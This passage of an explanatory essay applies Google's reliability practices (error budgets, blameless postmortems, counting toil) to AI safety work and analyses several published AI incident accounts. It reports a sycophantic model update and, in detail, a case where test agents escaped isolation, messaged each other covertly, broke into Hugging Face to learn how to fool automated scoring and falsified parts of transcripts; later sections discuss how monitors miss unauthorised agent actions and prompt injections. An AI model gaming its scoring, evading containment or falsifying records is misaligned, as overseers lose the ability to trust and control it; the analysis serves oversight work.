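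In another case, a gradual response leaves users with worse service for two months. A faulty release raises the error rate to 0.15%, and the developers get involved after about a week. They ship a fix on day 16, but it doesn't work, and by then undoing two weeks of daily releases is impractical. Releases stop on day 20. The developers find the flaw in the system's design only after the problem goes to executives on day 60.

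The graded policy avoids pointless freezes, but it brings back the judgement that Treynor Sloss wanted to remove. Someone has to decide whether a fault is likely to recur, and the developers waiting to launch have an interest in the answer. Hidalgo goes further and would use the budget mainly to start a discussion about what is happening and what to do about it. That suits a team with unusual problems, but if the discussion begins only after the budget has run out, the outcome may again depend on who negotiates better. Tipton and Bramley at least settle the stages in advance and limit the argument to whether a fault is likely to recur.

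### Fear of committing to a number

Strict consequences may also discourage teams from setting targets at all. An engineer at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, argues in *SLOs are not just about error budgets* that teams avoid committing to a number because they fear using up the budget too early in the month. On the same podcast as Hidalgo, Singer described meeting companies that had decided they could not stop releases as Google does, and so gave up on SLOs.

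The Grafana engineer values SLOs for their alerts. Before the company adopted SLOs, one alert woke people every few days, sometimes several times a day. Afterwards it woke them every few weeks, usually for something they could fix. Other teams copied the rules willingly, and most started with a default target of 99.9%, because nothing happened to a team that missed it. The engineer would not slow releases after one incident on the first of the month, even one that used 95% of the error budget, but would after three outages in a week.

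Department heads at Grafana disagreed when they read a draft, and one colleague wrote a reply with the opposite title. The company does delay or slow releases when its public services have nearly exhausted their budgets, because breaching its customer contracts costs it money. Both accounts are consistent with engineers setting targets for their own use and managers enforcing the ones that carry a financial penalty. An AI developer whose model helps someone commit fraud may not owe any customer a refund, so it would need another reason to enforce a limit on that kind of failure.

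### Changing the target or the count

A team that wants to keep launching can also loosen its SLO. Google's *Embracing Risk* explicitly allows developers who are having trouble releasing features to choose a lower target, which gives them a larger budget. That can be the right decision, because the old target may have been stricter than users needed. Treynor Sloss objects to changing the target after a miss, when the people deciding have a launch waiting. McCoy and Forsgren recommend regular reviews, as often as every one to three months at first, but more than half of the SLO users they surveyed had no regular reviews, and 12% reviewed their targets after exceeding an error budget.

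Teams can keep the same target but change what counts as a failure. GitLab once raised the threshold for counting a request as too slow to five seconds, because the previous limit didn't suit every part of the site. It later let groups set limits for their own features. The change was reasonable, since some operations take longer than others. But it would have improved the figures even if no page loaded any faster, and a chart of the budget alone could not show whether pages had sped up or the limit had been loosened.

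GitLab also decided not to count errors that engineers only record in a log. Only requests that end in a server error, background jobs that crash and a few other measured failures, such as slow responses, use up the budget. Engineers can therefore log problems freely without worrying that a fuller record will stop a launch. A wrong answer sent promptly and without an error code also uses none of the budget, as with the league table in the phone game.

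A count can be wrong even when nobody is trying to cheat. Evernote first measured its availability with an automated test visit every minute, and registered a failure only after at least 75 seconds. Its database sometimes failed and recovered repeatedly, so a serious outage could use none of the error budget. Thurgood's policy would still require developers to work on reliability after such an outage, but only once someone noticed that the count was wrong. Thousands of customers had complained on Twitter about outages that Evernote considered small. The company reviewed its targets and later began counting users' own requests.

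## Blameless postmortems at Google and at AI developers

An error budget shows how much has failed but not why. Engineers write postmortems to work out the causes and agree on repairs. A postmortem also gives them evidence of their work to prevent a repeat.

### When a team has to write one

In Thurgood's policy for the phone game, the team must write a postmortem if a single incident causes more than 200 failed requests, which is 20% of the four-week error budget. The faulty release that made a tenth of requests fail for an hour used 15% of the budget, so it would not require a postmortem. It would have required one if the team had taken more than about 81 minutes to reverse the release. A complete outage would reach the threshold in about eight minutes.

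A small fault that keeps recurring might never use 20% of the error budget in a single incident. Thurgood therefore adds a rule that if one class of outage uses more than 20% of the budget over a quarter, the team must put a top-priority repair in its plan for the next quarter.

Google also lists triggers that don't depend on a budget, including any data loss, an on-call engineer having to step in, a problem that takes too long to resolve, and a failure that the monitoring missed. Anyone with a stake in the service can also ask for a postmortem. Google wants teams to set these criteria before an incident, so that everyone knows when one is necessary.

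### What it contains and who checks it

A postmortem describes the incident, its impact, what people did about it, its causes and the follow-up actions. A checklist that Medrano (2022) presented at a reliability engineering conference also includes an owner, the number of users affected, any lost revenue and how long the service missed its SLO. The timeline begins when the fault entered the system, which may be long before the outage. It then gives the times when engineers detected, escalated, mitigated and resolved the problem. A team that records these times for every outage can calculate its average time to detect a problem and show managers whether that average is falling.

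At Google, a group of senior engineers reviews the draft postmortem. They check whether the impact assessment is complete, whether the root-cause analysis is deep enough and whether the repairs have the right priority. Google writes that an unreviewed postmortem "might as well never have existed". After the review, the team shares the document more widely and adds it to a collection of past incidents.

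After a large incident, Thurgood's policy requires at least one repair with P0 priority, the level that also allows a fix to be released during a freeze. Each repair also needs an owner, or it will tend to wait behind features that have one. Google's *Part II. Practices*, a chapter of the 2018 workbook, counts writing a postmortem as operational work and a large repair, such as redesigning a fragile system, as a project. Thurgood notes that quarterly plans at Google are public and that teams have to answer for them, so colleagues can see whether a plan includes a promised repair.

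### The case for leaving out blame

A blameless postmortem assumes that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. If an engineer entered a wrong setting, the reviewers ask why the instructions were unclear or why the system accepted the setting, because the company can fix those problems. Shaming the engineer would leave them in place and encourage others to hide their mistakes.

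In 2014 a Google engineer told a company-wide meeting how a release he had tested thoroughly still took down a critical service. He reversed the release at once, so the outage lasted four minutes. An audience of thousands, including Google's founders, applauded him, and colleagues gave him two small bonuses.

Treating him this way probably encouraged others to admit their mistakes, but he was applauded for a rescue rather than for preventing a failure. Google also recommends rewarding good postmortems in performance reviews, which gives some credit to the people who work out how to prevent the next failure.

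Critics object that blamelessness weakens accountability. If nobody is blamed, a careless engineer or a manager who ignored a warning may have no reason to change. Google in effect answers this by holding teams responsible for the repair instead of punishing someone for the mistake. This works for honest errors but less well for recklessness. Aviation authorities that protect pilots who report their own mistakes generally don't extend that protection to deliberate violations.

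The objection is stronger for senior managers. "The process did not escalate the warning" may be true, but somebody designed the process and decided how many people would run it.

Google claims that a truly blameless culture makes systems more reliable. It bases this claim on its own experience, not on a comparison of teams that avoid blame with teams that assign it.

### Adding up the causes

Google's teams all use the same postmortem template, so its analysts can count causes across thousands of incidents. The template records an outage's trigger separately from its root cause. According to Google's totals, new releases and configuration changes triggered 68% of outages, but the root causes were more varied.

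| Root cause | Share of outages |
|---|---|
| Software | 41.35% |
| Failures in the development process | 20.23% |
| Complex system behaviour | 16.90% |
| Deployment planning | 6.74% |
| Network failure | 2.75% |

Development processes and deployment planning together account for 27%. Punishing whoever pressed the button would leave those causes in place.

Two engineers who made their own counts also found that changes cause much of the damage. In *Reading postmortems*, Luu looked at public accounts of outages and found that configuration bugs were the most common cause of the really bad ones. In *Incidents*, Subbu ranked triggers by their effect on customers, and changes came first. "Config drift", in which the settings of machines that should be identical gradually diverge, came second and contributed to about a fifth of the impact.

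A team can use totals like these to argue for a repair before the next outage and to claim credit afterwards. For example, a team that builds a safer way to change settings could point to the 31% of outages triggered by configuration changes, then show whether that share falls. Outsiders can't do this with Google's published figures, because they combine the years from 2010 to 2017. The figures are also percentages, so one cause's share can fall just because another cause has grown.

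The totals cover only causes, so they don't show how many of the promised repairs teams completed. Google recommends a separate paper on the subject, *Postmortem Action Items: Plan the Work and Work the Plan*, which suggests that teams don't always follow through. Without completion rates, a large collection of postmortems may not be evidence that a company fixes the problems it finds.

### Four accounts from AI developers

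AI developers have published several accounts of their own failures that resemble postmortems. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The software developer Simon Willison had called the company's first explanation "relatively thin", but he compared the longer account to a good outage postmortem in a post with the same title (Willison, 2025).

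A few months later, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three infrastructure bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose weaker responses too often.

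In spring 2026 users complained again, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the problem to three product changes. LeadDev reported that one of them limited the model to 25 words between certain steps of its work, which measurably reduced the quality of its code.

The most serious case is a break-in in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

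OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, with a summary in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The research organisation METR published an outside investigation the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

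### Who noticed first

| Incident | First warning | Developer fixed or stopped it | Account published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Testers, before the launch | Rollback began 28 April 2025 | 2 May 2025 |
| Three faults in Claude | Users, early August 2025 | By 12 September 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| Claude Code | Users, from about March 2026 | By 20 April 2026 | April 2026 |
| Hugging Face breach | An internal team, late May 2026 | From 19 July 2026 | 26 August 2026 |

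In every case, people noticed something wrong well before the developer fixed it. Some testers told OpenAI that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off. But the update did well on standard evaluations and a small group of users liked it, so OpenAI launched it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

Treynor Sloss's engineers could rely on measurements without having to judge launches themselves, but for GPT-4o the measurements were wrong where human judgement was right. OpenAI had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes pushed the model towards agreeing with people. An SLO based on user ratings might have shown the update as an improvement.

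Anthropic relied heavily on users to notice problems. One of its three faults in 2025 affected a small percentage of requests to one model from 5 August to 4 September and got worse from 29 August, according to the company's incident log, cited in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). Because the faults overlapped, users reported different symptoms, which made the causes harder to find. This happened again in 2026, when each change to Claude Code affected a different group of users on its own schedule, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Google's rule requiring a postmortem when monitoring misses a failure would have applied both times.

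OpenAI had several chances to catch the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach. In late May an internal team saw an agent posting on an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity took down an internal system. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the system and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and the main break-in ran from 11 to 13 July.

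A trigger based on customers' error budgets would never have fired, because OpenAI's customers lost no service and no data. Google's rule requiring a postmortem when on-call engineers step in would have applied after the July outage at the latest. But the leaders handling that outage didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. They might have learned of it from a shared collection of past incidents, if someone had written up what the team saw in May.

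Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Another security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

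### How far the causes go

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update explains the causes well. It describes how several changes that looked beneficial separately may have combined to weaken the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also identifies a gap in the launch process, which had no required test for sycophancy even though researchers at the company were studying related behaviour.

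The Hugging Face reports explain in more detail why the models behaved as they did. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Training had also rewarded some forms of cheating and unauthorised communication, and the agents rarely gave up.

OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's summary also mentions this motive. The two motives call for different repairs, because keeping the answers off the internet would do little to stop agents from trying to fool the scoring.

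Neither report explains why the warning from May didn't reach the people who needed it. OpenAI limited its report to technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's investigation process or its planned repairs. Google's reviewers ask whether the root cause is deep enough, and they would have reason to send back a draft with this gap. Security specialists quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also thought OpenAI's report left broader governance questions unanswered.

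### Promised repairs

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behavioural problems, even when the evidence was a tester's impression. Its plan after the Hugging Face breach is much longer and covers security, monitoring, training and incident response. Neither account names an owner or deadline for any repair. OpenAI may have both internally, and it has good reason not to publish employees' names, but it could publish the responsible teams and the dates. The "Changes made" section of the 2026 plan also includes tools that OpenAI was still developing, so a reader can't easily tell which repairs are finished.

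Some of the promises are specific enough to check. When an automated monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An auditor could count how often staff follow this rule.

OpenAI also tested its fixes against the original incident. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a new test based on the same kind of task, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Engineers can use such figures to show how much a safeguard helps without waiting for another incident. However, the figures may overstate the benefit, because OpenAI used hindsight about this incident to improve the monitors in its review, and the next failure may be different.

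Outsiders can judge follow-up only by watching what happens later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that Anthropic said it was changing its internal processes after the 2025 faults. Seven months after its postmortem on those faults, Anthropic published another about a decline in quality that users had complained of for weeks. The causes were different, so the earlier repairs may have worked. But under a rule like Thurgood's, a manager could treat slow detection as a single class of failure and give it top priority in the next plan.

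In both of OpenAI's accounts, warnings also failed to stop the work. In 2025 OpenAI launched a model despite its testers' doubts, and in 2026 it continued a test after staff had seen agents break the rules. The people and the risks were different, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its earlier promise, but both incidents would fall under the same cause in a company-wide tally.

### Why candour is harder for AI developers

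Most of Google's postmortems stay inside the company. When a company publishes an account of harm to others, its admissions can be used against it in a lawsuit or by a regulator. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which does not admit a failure. In the summary it published the same day, it admitted one by writing that they "should have".

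Outside lawyers took part in OpenAI's response, and some of the technical experts worked for those lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way to keep the findings confidential if someone sues. There is no evidence that lawyers chose the milder wording, but an engineer writing for colleagues would have less reason to worry about wording.

Outside investigators face a similar pressure. METR took no payment from OpenAI beyond free use of its models, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

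The argument for blamelessness can also be applied to a whole company, which may hide its failures if disclosing them brings punishment. But a company has more control than an engineer over what others learn, and it profits from the launches that safety work delays. The case for leniency is therefore weaker for a company, especially when the people harmed had no say in the risk.

Hugging Face was at least able to investigate for itself, and it published its postmortem on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged OpenAI's report notably less technical and noted that it omitted the instructions the agents had received. Readers can check the two companies' accounts against each other. But a person who made a bad decision because a sycophantic model encouraged it has no server logs to publish,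 and may never connect the decision to the update.

AI developers also have to explain the model's behaviour. Google assumes that people had good intentions to protect them, so that they will speak openly, but investigators can't assume that a model was trying to do what its developer wanted. Calling the model "misaligned" explains as little as "human error" does, so investigators have to ask what in its training or task produced the behaviour, as OpenAI did when it examined the impossible tasks and the rewards for cheating.

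The model's records may also be unreliable, whereas an engineer investigating a web outage can usually trust that the server didn't alter its logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

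## Counting toil

Engineers who spend their days on toil have little time for the repairs that a postmortem recommends. Google has to count toil to enforce its limit on it, and the count also lets managers see work they might otherwise never notice.

### What counts as toil

Google lists six characteristics of toil, and the more of them a task has, the more likely it is to be toil.

| Mark | How to recognise it |
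|---|---|
| Manual | A person does it by hand, even if that only means starting a script |
| Repetitive | The team does it over and over, so a first or second attempt doesn't count |
| Automatable | A machine could do it as well, or a better design would remove the need for it |
| Tactical | It interrupts people and makes them react, instead of following a plan |
| No enduring value | The service is in the same state afterwards |
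| Grows with the service | Twice as many users or servers means about twice as much work |

In an example from Google's workbook, an engineer logs in to a web server because its folder for temporary files is 95% full, and deletes old logs. The folder will fill up again, and a company with more servers will have more full folders. Changing the program so that it stopped filling the folder would be engineering, because the improvement would last.

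Google classes meetings, hiring and goal-setting as overhead rather than toil, because they have no direct connection to running a service. Tedious work with lasting value, such as clearing the clutter out of a service's alert settings, isn't toil either. In *Identifying and tracking toil using SRE principles*, Harvieux adds that engineers and managers sometimes mistake complexity for toil. A change to a complicated system can be as tiring as toil and still be worth making.

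### The 50% cap

On-call duty sets a minimum for toil. A typical reliability engineer at Google spends one week of each rotation as the first person to receive alerts and another week as the backup. The minimum share of time is therefore two weeks divided by the number of people in the rotation:

- six people: 2 ÷ 6 = 33%
- eight people: 2 ÷ 8 = 25%

With four people it would be 50%, which is Google's limit, so the team would have no room for any other routine work.

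Google applies the limit to an average over several quarters or a year, because toil comes in bursts. Its quarterly surveys found that reliability engineers spent about 33% of their time on toil. Some reported none, because they worked only on development projects and were never on call, while others reported 80%. Google sees such high figures as a sign that managers may need to spread toil more evenly. The engineers' largest source of toil was non-urgent messages about the service, followed by urgent alerts and then releases.

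The cap covers somewhat more than toil, because operational work in Google's *Practices* also includes incident response and postmortems. Google has found that a third of a team's time is about right for operational work. Engineers who do much less of it may start to forget how their service behaves.

Treynor Sloss told Murphy that quarterly reviews measure each team's operational load from outside, because a team can get used to a heavy load and stop noticing it. Teams that consistently spend less than half their time on development "get redirected or get dissolved". Google also has milder remedies. According to its first book, managers can reassign bugs and tickets to the product's developers and put those developers on call until the load falls back to 50%. They can also hire more engineers without giving the team more services to run. Google's *Embedding an SRE to Recover from Operational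 Overload* suggests temporarily transferring an engineer into the team to help it improve.

Sending work back to developers gives them a reason to build systems that need less attention. Without intervention, the workload tends to get worse because Google's services typically grow faster than its staff.

### Requests that nobody could see

A cap is useful only if managers know how much toil there is. Harvieux describes a Google team that ran a data storage service from offices in Sydney and Mountain View, California. The Sydney engineers were frustrated because their colleagues in Mountain View kept promising project work and never finishing it. The Mountain View engineers complained of being overworked. The two offices met regularly, but the Sydney engineers couldn't help because they didn't know what was taking up their colleagues' time.

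An engineer from Sydney visited Mountain View and saw developers interrupting the engineers there all day, in person and by instant message. The team decided that everyone had to file requests as tickets. The change took three months, because the Mountain View engineers had learned to jump in and help with every emergency. Afterwards, the team could see how many requests arrived and how long they took, divide the work between the two offices, and find the recurring problems that needed a permanent fix.

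Jamie Wilkinson, an engineer on the team, called it "a watershed moment" when everyone saw the rates of incoming and outgoing tickets. He concluded that people agree with you once you measure the right thing and show it to them. The Mountain View engineers had looked unproductive because they were busy helping people, and the tickets corrected that impression. Harvieux doesn't report how much toil fell, so the case is better evidence that counting can settle an argument than that it reduces work.

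Harvieux recommends recording only the type of task, who did it, and whether it took less than an hour, several hours or days of hands-on time. A more detailed log would itself be a burden and make people feel micromanaged. A team that uses tickets may still overlook its toil, because users get what they ask for and, when the work is spread evenly, nobody has enough of it to complain.

Tickets were harder to compare across all of Google, because toil differed so much from team to team. Another engineer, Vivek Rau, therefore surveyed the whole reliability organisation every three months. Harvieux gives a sample survey with these questions:

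- What fraction of your time did you spend on toil, on average, over the past four weeks?
- How happy are you with that amount?
- What are your three largest sources of toil?
- Do you have a long-term engineering project in your quarterly objectives, and if so, what fraction of your time did you spend on it?
- Is there toil your team could automate but doesn't, because the toil itself takes up the time?

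The last question asks, in effect, whether the team is in the capability trap.

### How much toil engineers report

Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026) puts median toil across the industry at 34%. A quarter of respondents put their toil at 20% or less and a quarter at 50% or more. The figures come from the survey that also asked whether teams measure how performance affects revenue. It ran in July and August 2025 and received 418 responses, 68% from North America, according to LogicMonitor (2026), the monitoring company that owns Catchpoint.

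The median a year earlier was 20%, according to Catchpoint's *SRE Report* (2026), a commentary on the results. The difference may overstate how much engineers' work changed, because the earlier survey had only 301 responses and different people may have answered.

People also disagree about what to count. Catchpoint's *SRE Report 2023* describes a discussion in which reliability engineers named the parts of their jobs they considered toil. Nearly 80% of these tasks failed at least one of Google's six criteria for toil. The survey's co-author took this as a sign that people misuse the word, and doubted whether anyone can quantify toil. But Google doesn't require a task to meet all six criteria, so many of the engineers may have been right. A team can avoid some of this confusion by agreeing on a list of tasks and comparing its own figures from month to month.

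In the 2025 survey, 49% of those whose organisations had adopted AI said it had reduced toil, 35% saw no change and 16% said toil had increased. Among directors, 60% reported a reduction, compared with 38% of engineers without management duties. Catchpoint suggests that directors see faster summaries and shorter meetings, while engineers have to check the AI's output and recover when it acts on incomplete data. A manager who relied on the directors' impression could underestimate the remaining toil.

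### A safety team's month

Much of the routine work in AI safety fits Google's definition of toil. A team may have to run the same evaluations on each new version of a model, sort conversations that a classifier has flagged, and fill in a checklist for each release. The evaluations and checklists grow with the number of versions more than with the number of users, but work that grows this way can still be toil. Catchpoint's 2023 article cites a similar case from 2019, in which reliability teams had to check each new service by hand before taking it on, and the number of services limited how far the teams could grow.

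Suppose a safety team has six people who each work 160 hours a month, or 960 hours in total. This month they spend 30 hands-on hours testing each of four versions of a model and four minutes sorting each of 3,000 flagged conversations.

| Work | Hours | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running evaluations on four versions | 120 | Toil |
| Filling in four release checklists | 60 | Toil |
| Sorting 3,000 flagged conversations | 200 | Disputed |
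| Investigating one incident and writing the postmortem | 80 | Other operational work |
| Meetings, hiring and training | 140 | Overhead |
| Building a new evaluation and improving a classifier | 360 | Project work |

Toil takes 40% of the team's time if sorting conversations counts as toil, and 19% if it doesn't. Operational work, including sorting and the incident, comes to 460 hours, or 48%, just under Google's 50% cap. But projects get only 38%, and Google wants them to get at least half. The team meets the first rule but not the second because overhead takes up the other 15%. If the team leaves overhead out of the total, operational work rises to 56% and exceeds the cap. The team should therefore decide how to count its hours before anyone has a reason to prefer one result.

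The average may also hide who does the work. If two people sort all the conversations and the other four share the remaining toil, the two spend 63% of their time on toil and the others 28%.

Suppose the company wants six versions a month instead of four, and the number of flagged conversations rises by half. Toil, including the sorting, grows from 380 hours to 570. If overhead and incident work stay the same, project time falls from 360 hours to 170. The team lead can show managers this calculation before they agree to the faster schedule. Otherwise, the managers may learn only months later that the new evaluation is late.

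The team can also use the count to decide what to automate. Suppose it spends 150 hours writing software that sets up the evaluations and collects the results, which cuts the hands-on time from 30 hours per version to five. At four versions a month, this saves 100 hours a month, so the team recovers the time it spent in six weeks, not counting maintenance. Hours when the tests run unattended don't count, because Google measures only the time a person spends on a task.

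An engineer can show those 100 hours to a manager without waiting for an incident. They are evidence that the team works more efficiently, but whether the model is any safer depends on what the team does with the time.

### Reading transcripts

Sorting conversations is the hardest task to classify. It is repetitive and grows with the number of users, but someone has to judge what each user intended. Google says a task that needs human judgement is probably not toil, so by that test the team could leave out all 200 hours.

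Google's first book warns against using this exemption too freely. It describes a service that alerts its engineers several times a day, where each alert requires a complex response and plenty of judgement. Google considers such a service badly designed, and counts the time spent judging its alerts as "definitely toil" until someone rebuilds it.

By the same reasoning, if a classifier flags nearly every mention of a toxin, most of the reading is toil, because a better classifier would make it unnecessary. Reading isn't toil when it uncovers a new way around a safeguard and the team uses that to improve the classifier. The team could record whether each conversation led to a change or was a familiar false alarm. If 2,700 of the 3,000 were familiar false alarms, 180 of the 200 hours would count as toil.

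The team can use that record to separate the two only afterwards. A reader may have to go through many familiar conversations to find a new one, so the team can't just stop reading the 2,700. In its warning, Google also assumes that engineers can design the problem away. That works for a folder that keeps filling up, but people who want to misuse a model will look for another method once a safeguard improves, so some of the reading will remain.

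Whether a machine can do the sorting also changes over time. In a 2023 article, Catchpoint asked whether a task becomes toil when new technology makes it possible to automate. A language model can now sort conversations, but people still have to check its decisions. The team should count the time people spend checking, or automation will appear to save more time than it does.

Automating all contact with the models would also be a mistake. OpenAI's testers noticed something about GPT-4o that standard evaluations had missed. A safety team that never used the models or read their conversations might lose the ability to do this, much as Google's engineers may forget how a service behaves when they do too little operational work.

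Release checklists are easier to divide into toil and judgement. Copying test results into a form is toil that software can do. Deciding whether the results justify a launch takes judgement, and a company may want a named person to decide even if a machine could.

### Cutting toil by skipping tests

Google's workbook says that a team with too much toil should first consider rejecting some of it, after weighing the effort a task takes against the consequences of leaving it undone. The team might also handle small requests in batches. Batching would suit some safety work, such as reviewing familiar false alarms, but a delay could be dangerous if a conversation awaiting review is from someone planning an attack.

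Rejecting work is riskier because a safety team could halve its toil by skipping evaluations or closing flagged conversations unread, and it might see no harm for months. Managers should therefore look at the toil figure alongside the number of evaluations skipped and conversations closed unread.

Google's remedy of sending excess work back to developers would also be risky for safety evaluations, because developers have an interest in their own model passing. They could still take over setting up the tests and fixing the software, while the safety team chose the tests and judged the results.

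The workbook also suggests that reliability engineers may ignore some operational tasks as long as this doesn't use up the service's error budget. A safety team would need a similar limit on model failures before it could safely do the same.

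## A budget for model failures that can be counted

An error budget suits failures that happen often enough for a monthly count to show a trend, while harms too rare to count need other methods. At a large AI developer, three kinds of failure are probably frequent enough: harmful answers that get past the safeguards, successful prompt injections, and agent actions that the user did not authorise. A prompt injection succeeds when the model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads, such as a web page or an email.

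The arithmetic is the same as for a website, but a web server logs most of its errors automatically, while someone has to look for a model's failures.

### Choosing a unit and a denominator

| Failure | What counts as one | Divide by | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | An answer that breaks a written policy and reaches the user | Requests for that kind of content | Reviewers who read a sample, or people who report it |
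| Prompt injection | A task in which the model obeys planted instructions | Tasks in which the model read outside material | Software that compares the model's actions with the user's request |
| Unauthorised action | A task with at least one action outside the user's permission | All tasks that agents carried out | Software that checks the agents' logs, the user, or the owner of the affected system |

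The unit matters because one failure can be counted as many. An agent might delete 500 files in a single task. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which a developer could record as one incident or as 700 failures. Counting tasks is a reasonable compromise, as long as the team also records how much damage each task caused.

The choice of denominator can make safeguards look better than they are. Suppose a model gives 50 harmful answers about weapons in a month when it handles 100 million requests, or one in 2 million. If only 10,000 of those requests asked for help with a weapon, the safeguards failed on one in 200 of them. The first rate would fall if more people used the model to write emails, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

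Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to be properly assessed unless the conditions it will work in are defined first. She recommends following the makers of self-driving cars, who describe the conditions in which a car should drive safely. A developer that followed this advice would set separate budgets for an agent that tests code and one that answers a company's email.

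A budget set as a rate also allows more harm as use grows. At one failure per 100,000 tasks, the budget allows 200 failures in 20 million tasks and 400 in 40 million. Each user faces the same risk, but the people harmed are often outsiders, who are exposed to twice as many failures. A developer could therefore limit the total as well as the rate.

For prompt injections, developers know the number of attempts only in their own tests, where they plant the instructions themselves. A test result means little without its conditions, such as which safeguards were on, what the agent could do, and how many tries the attacker got. If an attack works 1% of the time and each try is independent, an attacker with 100 tries succeeds at least once with a probability of

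1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

OpenAI's hundredfold improvement in its test after the Hugging Face breach is a ratio, so it can't show whether a model is within a limit on failures per 100,000 tasks. To determine that, a team would need the underlying failure rates and some reason to think that real tasks resemble the test.

### Nine hundred flags

Suppose a developer's error budget allows unauthorised actions in one of every 100,000 tasks. Its agents carry out 20 million tasks in four weeks, so the budget is 200 tasks. A monitor, which is software that reads the agents' logs, flags 900 tasks. Reviewers check all of them and find unauthorised actions in 90, or 10%.

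Ninety is well under 200, but the monitor doesn't catch every failure. The developer estimates the total by dividing the number of confirmed failures by the share that the monitor catches.

| Share caught | Estimated failures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90 ÷ 0.60 = 150 | Releases continue |
| 45% | 90 ÷ 0.45 = 200 | Exactly at the limit |
| 40% | 90 ÷ 0.40 = 225 | Releases stop |

The decision therefore depends on a figure that nobody observes directly, because doing so would require knowing about the failures the monitor missed. A manager with a launch waiting has an incentive to believe the figure is 60%, and the 900 flags can't disprove it.

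The confirmed count also depends on judgement, because reviewers have to decide what the user authorised, and users' instructions are often vague. Even if the monitor catches 60%, another 31 confirmed cases would put the agents over the limit.

Budgeting only for confirmed failures, rather than the estimated total, would penalise better monitoring. Suppose there are 225 failures a month and engineers improve the monitor so that it catches 60% of them instead of 40%. Confirmed failures rise from 90 to 135, and the agents appear to have become worse. Dividing the confirmed count by the share caught removes this effect, provided the team measures the share again after each improvement.

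### Estimating what the monitor misses

Engineers can stage violations and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 60 out of 100, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, which would put the true share of violations it catches above the critical 45%. This works only if the staged violations resemble real ones. Agents in the Hugging Face investigation had falsified parts of some transcripts, and a staged violation with an accurate log would be easier to catch than one with a falsified log.

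Reviewers could instead read a random sample of the tasks that the monitor did not flag. In the example, the monitor missed either 60 or 135 failures among nearly 20 million tasks. A sample of 10,000 would most likely contain none of them in either case. A sample of a million would contain about three or about seven, but at four minutes per task, the six-person team from the toil example would need nearly six years to read it. The team would do better to concentrate on tasks in which an agent could delete data or spend money, although it would then learn less about the rest.

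A team can estimate the total number of failures with less work by adding a second monitor and applying a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the first monitor finds 90 real failures, the second finds 80, and 48 appear on both lists. The first monitor caught 48 of the second's 80 failures, or 60%, so the estimated total is 90 ÷ 0.60 = 150. If only 32 appeared on both lists, the first monitor would have caught 40% and the estimate would be 225.

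The calculation assumes that the two monitors miss different things. If both miss the same well-hidden failures, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. Two monitors built on the same language model might well have this problem.

The team may know only that the monitor catches between 40% and 60% of failures. It should decide beforehand which end of the range to use. If it uses 40%, releases stop until someone shows that the monitor is better than that or reduces the failures. An engineer who proves through testing that the monitor catches at least 50% would have a result that managers notice, because releases could resume.

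### Risk classes and severity weights

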